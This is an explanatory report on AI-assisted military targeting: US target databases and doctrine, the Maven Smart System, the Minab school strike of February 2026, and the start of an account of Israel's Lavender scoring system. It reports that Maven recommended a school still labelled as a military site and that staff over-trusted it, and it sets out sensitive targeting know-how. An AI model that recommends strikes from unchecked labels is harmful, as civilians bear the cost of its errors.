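# How errors in target lists pass through AI-assisted military targeting

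## How does a place or a person get onto a target list, and what does the software do?

On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Eleven days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that US officers had set the target coordinates using outdated intelligence.

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon, or some other action, to it. Much of this work happens before any fighting starts, when intelligence staff compile target lists, which are records of places or people that a military has marked for possible attack. Commanders draw on those lists once a war begins. In recent years the United States, Israel and others have added software that gathers intelligence, points out possible targets and ranks ways of striking them. The software depends on the labels used to categorize places and people in the records, such as "naval base"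 or "member of an armed group". People assigned many of those labels years earlier, and some labels are wrong.

The US process is unusually well documented because much of the doctrine is public. The example used to explain it here is an invented walled compound beside a harbour, with a pier, a fuel store and three barracks.

### The record

The compound first appears in a report, after an imagery analyst notices patrol boats at the pier or someone mentions a garrison in an intercepted call. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, sorts the organisations involved by role. Contributors, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (satellite imagery) and the National Security Agency (intercepted communications), supply the source material. Producers turn it into an official record. They include the defence intelligence agencies, the armed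 services' intelligence centres, and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region of the world.

The record goes into the official US database of intelligence on foreign military sites. For decades this has been the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. An entry can be as simple as a satellite photo with an Excel spreadsheet, according to ClearanceJobs' *DIA Ramps Up New Database on Foreign Military Capabilities* (2023). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a repost of reporting by The Independent, says each target also gets a "basic encyclopedia" reference.

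Suppose the navy moves out of one barracks and a clinic moves in. The database entry changes only if somebody notices and somebody with the right permission edits it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with a "responsible producer" code can create, update or delete records in the controlled part of MIDB. Other approved producers can submit a change request, which a responsible producer then reviews. This keeps careless edits out, but it also means that a correction can need two organisations to act, the one that saw the clinic and the one that owns the record.

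GAO found in 2020 that MIDB relied heavily on people updating records by hand and could not use machine learning or automation. It could not hold all the information that forces needed, and it could track the organisation and position of foreign units only statically. Yet it fed hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations tools, including the Joint Targeting Toolbox, a set of programs that supports targeting across the services. An outdated label on the clinic could therefore appear in many tools, and an officer who saw it in two of them might mistake the repetition for confirmation.

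Keeping such a store current takes continual work. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, quotes an account of the analyst's job that describes checking whether old sourcing still holds as something analysts "have to constantly do". With manual updating, the number of entries rechecked in a year depends on how many analysts there are and what else they have to do.

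In 2018 DIA began building a replacement for MIDB, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. MARS is meant to take in far more data, including public sources, and to automate much of the processing. Its schedule has slipped. In November 2023 DIA's director expected full operation in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2023), but a year later the expected date was 2026 (Defense One, 2024). The programme's chief, Katherine Bukolt, also told AFCEA that 2026 would be the year when analysts did all their work in MARS and DIA could retire MIDB. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* narrowed that to early 2026. After the Minab strike, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, still described MIDB as central to US targeting and the transition as "years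 behind schedule". It added that at least two other intelligence databases had never been linked to the authoritative one. As of late 2026, there appears to have been no public announcement that MARS is fully operational.

Finishing MARS would not solve the problem of wrong entries either. MIDB restricts who may edit records, but DIA intended to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update them in MARS, and GAO found it unclear how the agency would check their quality in good time. Wider access might get the clinic's entry corrected sooner but also introduce errors into the entries for other sites. GAO also judged the technology for automatic data intake immature, and warned that DIA might struggle to validate the algorithms in a way that analysts could follow. Its only formal recommendation was for a plan to consult the system's users. DIA issued that plan in June 2021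 and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, but this is not evidence that the records are accurate.

### From record to target

A record of a foreign naval compound must go through further steps before it becomes a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, describes these steps as part of a six-phase cycle, which staff may run partly in parallel: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment of the result.

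In target development, analysts start with a whole system, such as the adversary's navy, identify the parts it depends on, and work down to single sites. If the harbour compound supports the patrol boats that the commander wants to stop, someone nominates it. Staff open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages with the intelligence, planning and legal information on the site, filed under the site's identifier in the national databases. The folder must include evidence for its claims. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes rules for citing sources to support a claim, such as that a building is a weapons cache and not a general store. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard and passes the command's quality control, the compound goes on the candidate target list.

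A proposed target may then be vetted. Agencies such as the CIA, the National Security Agency and DIA check that the intelligence behind it is accurate, including whether the site matches its description in the folder. Vetting is the step most likely to find the clinic, but it is optional. The commander starts it for targets that he or she considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because they say this "significantly strains" the agencies' capacity and draws effort away from the risky cases. The commander may still order the strike even after an adverse response.

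Rationing a scarce resource in this way can make sense, but the commander has to pick out the doubtful targets in advance, and an outdated entry may not look doubtful. A compound that has been listed in the database as a naval base for fifteen years, with a tidy folder, may seem one of the safer targets.

The doctrine is also slightly inconsistent, because its description of the next step refers to "all vetted candidate targets", as if vetting had always taken place. Practice may be stricter than the text. According to The Decoder's summary, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign, though the summary still describes the step as optional.

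Validation follows, and the doctrine requires it. A board or similar body checks that striking the compound would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when the military may use force. The board largely judges the target as the folder describes it. If the folder describes a naval barracks, the board considers whether striking a naval barracks would be lawful, and the answer will usually be yes. The board could challenge the description, but checking the intelligence is meant to happen during vetting.

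After validation, the compound goes onto the joint target list, or onto the restricted target list if a limit applies, such as a ban on a particular weapon. The air, land, sea and special operations components then nominate targets from these lists for a given period. Staff merge the nominations into a single ranked list, which usually has more targets than the available forces can handle. The commander then approves, changes or rejects the list.

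Removing a target from a list can be difficult. The Joint Chiefs call for responsive procedures for deletions as well as additions, but they also caution commanders that removing "one seemingly isolated target" may make a whole list ineffective and force planners to find a different set. An officer who questions one barracks because of a vague doubt is therefore also arguing against the plan that includes it.

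Planners meanwhile match weapons to the compound and set aimpoints, the exact coordinates where each weapon should land. They also use the earlier analysis to estimate collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. If the folder lists the third building as a barracks when it is a clinic, planners will estimate the harm around it and probably not count the patients inside. An accurate missile doesn't correct this error, because it will hit the clinic at the listed coordinates.

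The last check comes during execution, before the strike and the assessment that follows it. Staff are to determine whether planned targets still contribute to the objectives and whether the coordinates are right, and forces must have a positive identification, which is based on observing and analysing the target's characteristics. For planned targets, according to the doctrine, these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though they can also lead to a change or a cancellation. The Joint Chiefs add that the intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again, especially if much time has passed since validation. How much this check can find depends on who does it and what information they have. A ship's crew that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of miles away cannot see the target and must rely on imagery and records that others supply.

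Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or become available during the current operation, such as a mobile missile launcher. Staff make the same kinds of judgement as in deliberate targeting, but in hours or minutes. The general standards for intelligence also stay the same, though the Joint Chiefs accept that these targets may be less fully described before the attack. The harbour compound, which has stood in the same place for years, was a deliberate target, so there was time to check it again.

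### The no-strike list

US forces also keep a no-strike list of places and other entities that international law or the rules of engagement protect from attack, including hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the war. The Joint Chiefs say it is not a target list and describe it as continuously updated.

The no-strike list can be wrong in the same ways as the target list. Somebody has to learn that the clinic exists, find its location and enter it, so an empty search result means only that nobody has recorded a protected site there. If analysts had recorded the clinic, the conflict between the two lists could have stopped the strike. But the most likely reason for its absence is that nobody noticed the barracks had become a clinic, which is also why the old label stayed on the target list. When a site's use has changed, the two lists may not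 be independent safeguards, because the same missed observation can make both wrong.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The doctrine dates from 2018 and assumes that staff move information between many separate systems. US forces now combine intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes on the Maven Smart System, which puts much of that work on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public description of the system. It draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book on the project.

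The software's first function is to bring data together. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and documents. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

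The second is computer vision. Models scan video and satellite images, find objects that resemble those in their training data, and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. They can also count vehicles or people. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing the labels. These models are good at finding trucks and boats, but a building's purpose is often not visible from above, so the user will tend to rely on the building's record.

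The next step is choosing a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same interface and watches the result. Maven can also show where civilians are in the area. However, the ranking criteria in the demonstrations all concern how to hit the target, and none of them is a check on whether the target is labeled correctly.

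Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added later. They let an analyst question the system in ordinary language, search and summarise documents, and look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections over time. A former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Palantir supplies the models through its own AI layer, and Anthropic's Claude was the model in use when the Iran war began. The Pentagon has since designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

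Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the Iran war, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, which was ten times what was possible before.

Staff had prepared many of the entries long before, so the 86 seconds are not the time anyone spent on each target. "Help strike" also does not mean "choose". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build "massive target lists" ahead of possible wars. Faster software lets a force work through such a list sooner, but it doesn't make the list more up to date unless somebody uses the time saved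 to recheck it.

CSIS's other measure comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. Manson also quotes an unnamed official who credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but CSIS gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for errors. A cell of 20 also has far fewer people who might know that one of the barracks had closed.

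### Places, people and the person who decides

Most of the published US doctrine reads most naturally for places, such as the harbour compound. The 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish five types of target (facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual targets such as online accounts) and give each its own requirements. When an entry for a facility is wrong, it is usually because the information is out of date. A building stays where it is, so a recent satellite image or a public map may show that its use has changed. Membership of an armed group can't be seen in this way, so analysts or software infer it from contacts, movements or phone use. The label can therefore be wrong from the day it is created, and it is much harder to check from outside. Lavender, an Israeli system reported to score people in Gaza by their likely membership of an armed group, produced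 lists of individuals.

Maven, in the demonstrations CSIS describes, and Lavender, as reported, are decision-support systems, in which the software informs or recommends and a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, and requiring a human to approve every strike would address a good part of it. That rule would not protect the clinic, because people already approve the strike on the compound at several points, and each of them may be relying on the same entry.

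### Upstream error

The clinic's old label is an upstream error, meaning a mistake that a person or a system made in a record or label before it reached the ranking software or the approving officer. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, describes the typical form of this error, writing that the site at Minab had changed and the intelligence record "had not been adequately updated".

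A model can also make an error of its own, when the inputs are sound but the processing goes wrong. For example, a computer-vision model may put a yellow box marked "missile launcher" around a farm vehicle, or a language model may add a detail to its summary that none of the documents contain. A rough test is whether the error would remain if the software worked perfectly. A flawless ranking program would still recommend a weapon to use against the clinic if the record listed it as a barracks. Better training data or a better model may fix the mislabelled farm vehicle, but neither would correct the clinic's outdated record.

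The line between upstream errors and software errors is easy to draw for a single strike but harder over time, because a model's output can become the next system's input. Suppose a detector mislabels a warehouse, a hurried analyst accepts the label, and the entry goes into the database. To an officer who opens the folder two years later, this is an upstream error like any other, even though a machine made it. The automated intake that DIA plans for MARS could make such cases more common. "Upstream" therefore refers only to where a mistake enters the process, whether a person or a program made it. Semafor's sources blame the Minab strike on the people who compile target lists, and say AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. They may well be right about where that error began, but how the software and the speed it allowed affected the handling of the error afterwards is a separate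 question.

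## What went wrong before the Minab school strike?

The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Satellite images and the school's web pages document how the site changed. Accounts of what US officers knew and did are much less certain, because nearly all of them come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Several news outlets may have relied on the same officials, so matching reports do not necessarily confirm each other.

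### The site

Minab is in south-eastern Iran, about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, has a naval base there, and the school building was originally part of it. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a wall divided the building from the rest of the base. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, the wall was there by 2015 and separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016.

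Other changes were visible from above. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building had gone and that it had three public entrances. A sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, further walls separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it, so the school was not the only civilian site on the former military land. Images from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed people apparently playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

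It is unclear exactly when the school opened. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that by 2026 it had been there for several years and had its own website and active social media accounts. A representative of an Iranian teachers' union told the Associated Press, for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children from families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others were local children with no such connection.

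Semafor described the changes in the satellite images as subtle, and suggested that reviewers who did not compare new photos with old ones had little reason to doubt the military label. This is partly convincing, because military bases have sports fields too and a new wall inside a compound could mean many things. But public entrances and missing watchtowers are harder to explain on a working base, and finding the school's website required no skill in reading imagery. Anyone who set out to check what the building was would probably have found enough evidence, but a reviewer who glanced at a photo expecting to see a naval base could easily have missed it.

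### The 2019 remark

According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times investigation, at least one US analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the authoritative database. The information never reached commanders. An unnamed US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. The official said the discovery did not spread far enough among the intelligence and military staffs, and the people who developed targets did not know about the school.

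These versions differ on what the analyst recorded. If the analyst mentioned a school, a working link between the two systems might have been enough to prevent the strike. If the analyst noted only a new wall and new entrances, someone would still have had to work out what those changes meant. The inquiry is also examining how the missing link affected the targeting of the school, according to the Turkish outlet Harici.

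In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the department had "ignored" the analyst's concerns, and why the school stayed on the target list for years after US intelligence "warned that it should be removed" (Kaine, 2026). The letter cites press reports for the 2019 episode but goes somewhat further than they did. The officials who spoke to reporters said the analyst's remark stayed in the tool where the analyst had entered it. They did not describe a request to remove the target, or a commander who read such a request and refused it.

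Kaine also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what review follows. These may be the more useful questions. It is not publicly known whether this analyst could submit a change request for the database entry, tried to, or assumed that the remark in the other tool would be enough.

### How the label survived

An unnamed person familiar with the targeting process told The Washington Post that either DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command was probably responsible for keeping the Minab entry current.

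DIA had little reason to put Minab first. The New York Times reported that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and that Iran's navy was historically not a top priority. President Trump then made the navy a leading target of the war, so a naval site could be a high priority for attack even though updating its records had been a low one. Targeting was also short of staff. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs.

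US staff reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder's summary, but nobody updated the database. Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The details of those reviews are not public. If they were validations in the doctrine's sense, reviewers could have accepted the naval label each time without checking it.

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, adds that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up and about when the analyst made the remark. Pictures from that year should have shown the entrances and the play area, so the age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at the pictures closely, or the label came from still older material and nobody checked it against the pictures. CNN's unnamed sources described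 intelligence on some targets, including the school, as about ten years old, which points towards the older material.

Accounts also differ on what the label was. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times anonymously that the DIA coding that reached Central Command marked the school building as a military target. The same day, The Washington Post quoted an unnamed person saying that the US had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another unnamed person mentioned an arms depot in the area, but did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot.

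According to most later accounts, the records still listed the building as a Guard facility. This explanation has better support than the alternative, that officers meant to hit a depot and entered the wrong coordinates, but all of that support comes from anonymous sources. If officers did enter the wrong coordinates, the database is less to blame.

### Warnings before the war

On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of the data. According to Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, three unnamed sources said that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Both the old database, MIDB,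 and its planned replacement, MARS, indicated that the information needed updating before use, but commanders approved the targets anyway.

Two of the three sources said the reason was "expediency", because commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Cohen repeated the finding nine days later in a CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and reported that the sources believed the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

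The same sources said Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly, both in the last phase before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts could not update everything, so they started with what they called high-tier targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which can move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. According to 袁's summary of CNN's account, many lower-tier entries, including the school, were still out of date when the war began. An unnamed person familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that planners had also added hundreds of locations to the target set in the final weeks before the war. It is not clear whether the school was one of these late additions or had been on the list for years.

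Updating the mobile targets first was reasonable, because a launcher's position from last month is nearly worthless, while a building doesn't move. But the decision to strike on the first day buildings that nobody had checked yet was a separate one. Strikes on fixed sites could have waited, unless the sites posed an immediate threat or the plan depended on hitting them at once.

The 2019 remark concerned this particular site, but commanders never saw it. The alerts reached senior officers, but as CNN's sources described them, they concerned the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. The number of entries that carried such an alert is not public. If most did, a commander could not have told from the alert alone which entry was wrong. That is a partial defence of the commanders, but the alerts called for a check before use, which was the way to find out whether an entry was wrong.

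No named official has confirmed CNN's account. The Pentagon responded in July that the investigation was ongoing. Trump acknowledged that month that it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but he also questioned the evidence that an American missile was involved.

### Was the target vetted?

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether a commander ordered the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. Three unnamed people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. They were explaining how the system works under pressure and did not claim to know what happened to this target.

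Semafor's sources said human reviewers would normally look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw an anomaly, they would ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one before the Minab strike. Officers are also supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, people briefed on the inquiry, also speaking anonymously, said investigators did not yet know why the information had gone unchecked or whether DIA had newer data.

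An unnamed former senior defence official told The Washington Post that a three-star officer usually gives the final approval, though sometimes someone more senior does. The public does not know who approved this target.

Nobody may have vetted the entry before the war, or somebody may have vetted it using the same old material and passed it. CNN's reporting makes the first more likely, because its sources said that the alerts called for renewed vetting and that commanders went ahead without it. But making vetting compulsory would help only if the people doing it looked at something other than the existing folder.

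Bloomberg, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, reported in September that civilian-harm experts had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises that report. Wes Bryant, who became a branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. Bryant said it was already well known in the Pentagon that the list was out of date, but he did not say whether it included the Minab school. The unnamed official's statement that target developers did not know of the school suggests either that the school was not on the no-strike list or that nobody compared that list with the target list.

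### The strike of 28 February 2026

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs started falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. Staff at the Minab school decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country would close. Principals and teachers stayed to get the children out, according to testimony in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

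The time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, and a satellite image from about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. But a father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later.

The evidence about the weapon is stronger. According to Just Security, the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door, and experts found that photographs of missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles hit the school. The Associated Press could not verify the number, but found that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound. According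 to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the UN mission concluded that the missile had been aimed at the school. That finding fits an error in the target data better than a missile that went astray.

The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes. YAC News gives the mission's figure as at least 156. Keaten (2026), in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, reports at least 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which also implies at least 156 at the school. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name and put the total between 157 and 168. The Iranian authorities have said 168, while some early reports from Iran said at least 175. Several outlets have since given 168 as the number of children alone, plus 14 adults.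 Iran's judiciary announced early on that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120.

### Did AI play a part?

In March, the usual account was that AI had not caused the error. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame. The officials said the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably an ordinary human mistake. A week later, Semafor's sources blamed the people who had compiled an old list.

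Semafor identifies those sources as former military officials and people familiar with "aspects" of the bombing campaign. They knew how the US builds target lists, but much of what they said described normal practice, such as what kind of target the compound would have been and who would have reviewed it. Their account is strongest on the origin of the error, which the satellite record and the later leaks support, and weaker on whether Maven later affected how staff handled the entry. A former senior defence official was also reasoning from general knowledge when urging The Washington Post not to assume that Maven was involved. The official would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

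There was already evidence in March that Maven had done more than store the target list. The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Maven had suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during planning for the war. The report described the whole campaign and did not establish what the software had done with the Minab entry.

In the September account, which did concern Minab, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and that Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on proposed target lists from hours, in earlier conflicts, to minutes. Chennamkulath, who summarises the same reporting, lists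 the failures as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

Bloomberg's account carries more weight than Semafor's because its sources were closer to the evidence and spoke six months later, after investigators had interviewed service members. But these sources are also anonymous, the report they described is unpublished, and "too much confidence" is a judgement about what other people were thinking. Some sources may also have an interest in where the blame falls, such as an officer who would rather blame the software or someone who promoted the software and would rather blame the analysts.

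The Pentagon says that people, not Maven, select targets, and Defense One noted that its policy requires this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision at Minab, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

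These accounts can all be true of the same strike. Analysts could have left a wrong label in the database, Maven could have used that label and recommended the site, and staff could have trusted the recommendation before an officer approved the attack. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, so the Pentagon's statement does not contradict Bloomberg's account. A rule that people must select the targets doesn't limit how much they rely on Maven's recommendations.

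The harder conflict is between the officials who said in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and the people who in September listed reliance on AI among the failures. They may have been answering different questions. In March the main question was how a school had come to have a military label, and the software probably had nothing to do with that. By September the inquiry also covered why nobody had caught the mistake. The early assessment may also have been wrong.

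It is uncertain whether the US would have struck the school without Maven. Defense One argued that the strike indicates that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check the steps. Slower planning might have put fewer sites on the first day's list and given analysts time to reach the lower-tier entries. But the naval base was a priority and might have been on a shorter list too. Senior leaders also demanded speed, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders knew the data was old when they approved it. Better software would not have changed that decision unless it had blocked entries that nobody had rechecked.

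Semafor's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is compatible with all this, but it concerns a different use of AI. A program that compared satellite images over time, or searched the web for the address, could well have found the school, but only if the military had run it on that entry. Maven's reported role here was to rank and recommend sites.

Three details might settle some of this: what Maven displayed for the Minab entry, whether the alert about old data appeared beside the recommendation, and how long anyone looked at it. That information may be hard to recover. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, a spokesperson said the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. But Bloomberg's sources claimed to know that Maven had recommended the school, which suggests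 that there were records in the Minab case, or at least people who remembered.

Three unnamed sources told Cohen that DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence in depth after a notable strike, but that the Pentagon had not asked for such a review by early July. An unnamed US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace that review. The official also said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

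### Where someone could have caught the error

The table follows the entry from the change in the building's use to the final check. An asterisk marks a point that rests on unnamed sources. The last column is inference because the inquiry's conclusions are not public.

| Stage | What was wrong | Who could have seen it | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building leaves the base, 2013–2016 | The database kept the military label* | DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, whichever was responsible for the entry*; imagery analysts | Comparing new images with old ones and correcting the entry |
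| An analyst notices, 2019 | The remark stayed in a tool with no link to the authoritative database* | The analyst and other users of that tool | A link between the systems, or a change request that someone acted on |
| Later reviews | Reviewers kept the label*; the imagery was seven years old* | The reviewers, or anyone who searched for the school online | Checking what the building was before asking whether to strike it |
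| No-strike list | Staff cuts halted updates, according to Bryant; civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site* | Civilian-harm staff | A current entry for the school, compared with the target list |
| Preparation for war | Commanders bypassed alerts about old data*; analysts ran out of time for lower-tier targets* | Senior commanders and target developers | Holding back flagged targets until someone had rechecked them |
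| Ranking in Maven | Maven recommended the site for the first day*; some staff trusted its recommendations too much* | Central Command staff who used Maven | Checking the record behind the recommendation |
| Vetting and approval | Nobody has disclosed whether full vetting took place or who approved the target | The intelligence agencies and the approving officer | Vetting with current imagery and public sources |
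| Last 24 to 48 hours | It is unclear whether reviewers asked for a comparison of images* | The final reviewers | Looking at recent images, such as those from December 2025 that showed people in the yard |

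## How did doubtful labels enter Israel's Lavender system?

The school building in Minab had once belonged to a naval base, so its military label was correct until it went out of date. Israeli officers who used Lavender said that some labels in Gaza were already doubtful when they were assigned, and that a machine-learning system then learned from them.

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published jointly with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, who served in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. He shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication, so its report, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which appeared the same day, draws on the same six people.

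### Why the military wanted a machine

The officers said that in Israel's earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to collect evidence that the person belonged to Hamas's military wing, find their address and find out when they were home. The officers called this "incrimination", and sources told The Guardian that a legal adviser signed off on the decision. Staff could do this work by hand for a few dozen names.

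After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, regardless of rank. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members before the war and did not know who they were. The army therefore wanted software to find people it had few records on by comparing them with people it had tracked. This is difficult even with correct records, because a junior fighter who lives much like his neighbours may resemble them more than he resembles a commander.

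### How the score worked

Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software looked for characteristics that these people shared, then searched for them in everyone else. It scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

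Some of the technical detail comes from sources other than the six officers. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said the army had first used it in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or another tool based on the same technology, and identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning.

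A classifier usually learns from examples of both categories, which here would be confirmed members and confirmed civilians. In positive-unlabelled learning, the developers have only some confirmed members. Everyone else is unlabelled, including civilians and an unknown number of unidentified members. The algorithm finds traits that are more common among the confirmed members than in the rest of the population, and scores everyone else by how strongly they show those traits. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes Lavender this way in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a study of the system that he wrote with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. The algorithm learns what a member looks like from the confirmed examples, so its scores depend heavily on who is among them.

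The best-known examples of features that could be used to identify militants come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, which describes a "target machine" without naming Lavender. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These may be useful clues in peacetime, but in a war displaced families move repeatedly and many people lose or replace their phones. It is not known whether Lavender used these features. The Guardian noted that the officers who described the system did not specify what kinds of data the algorithm used or how it produced its results.

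### The training examples

One of the sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said it included data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and used civil defence workers as training examples.

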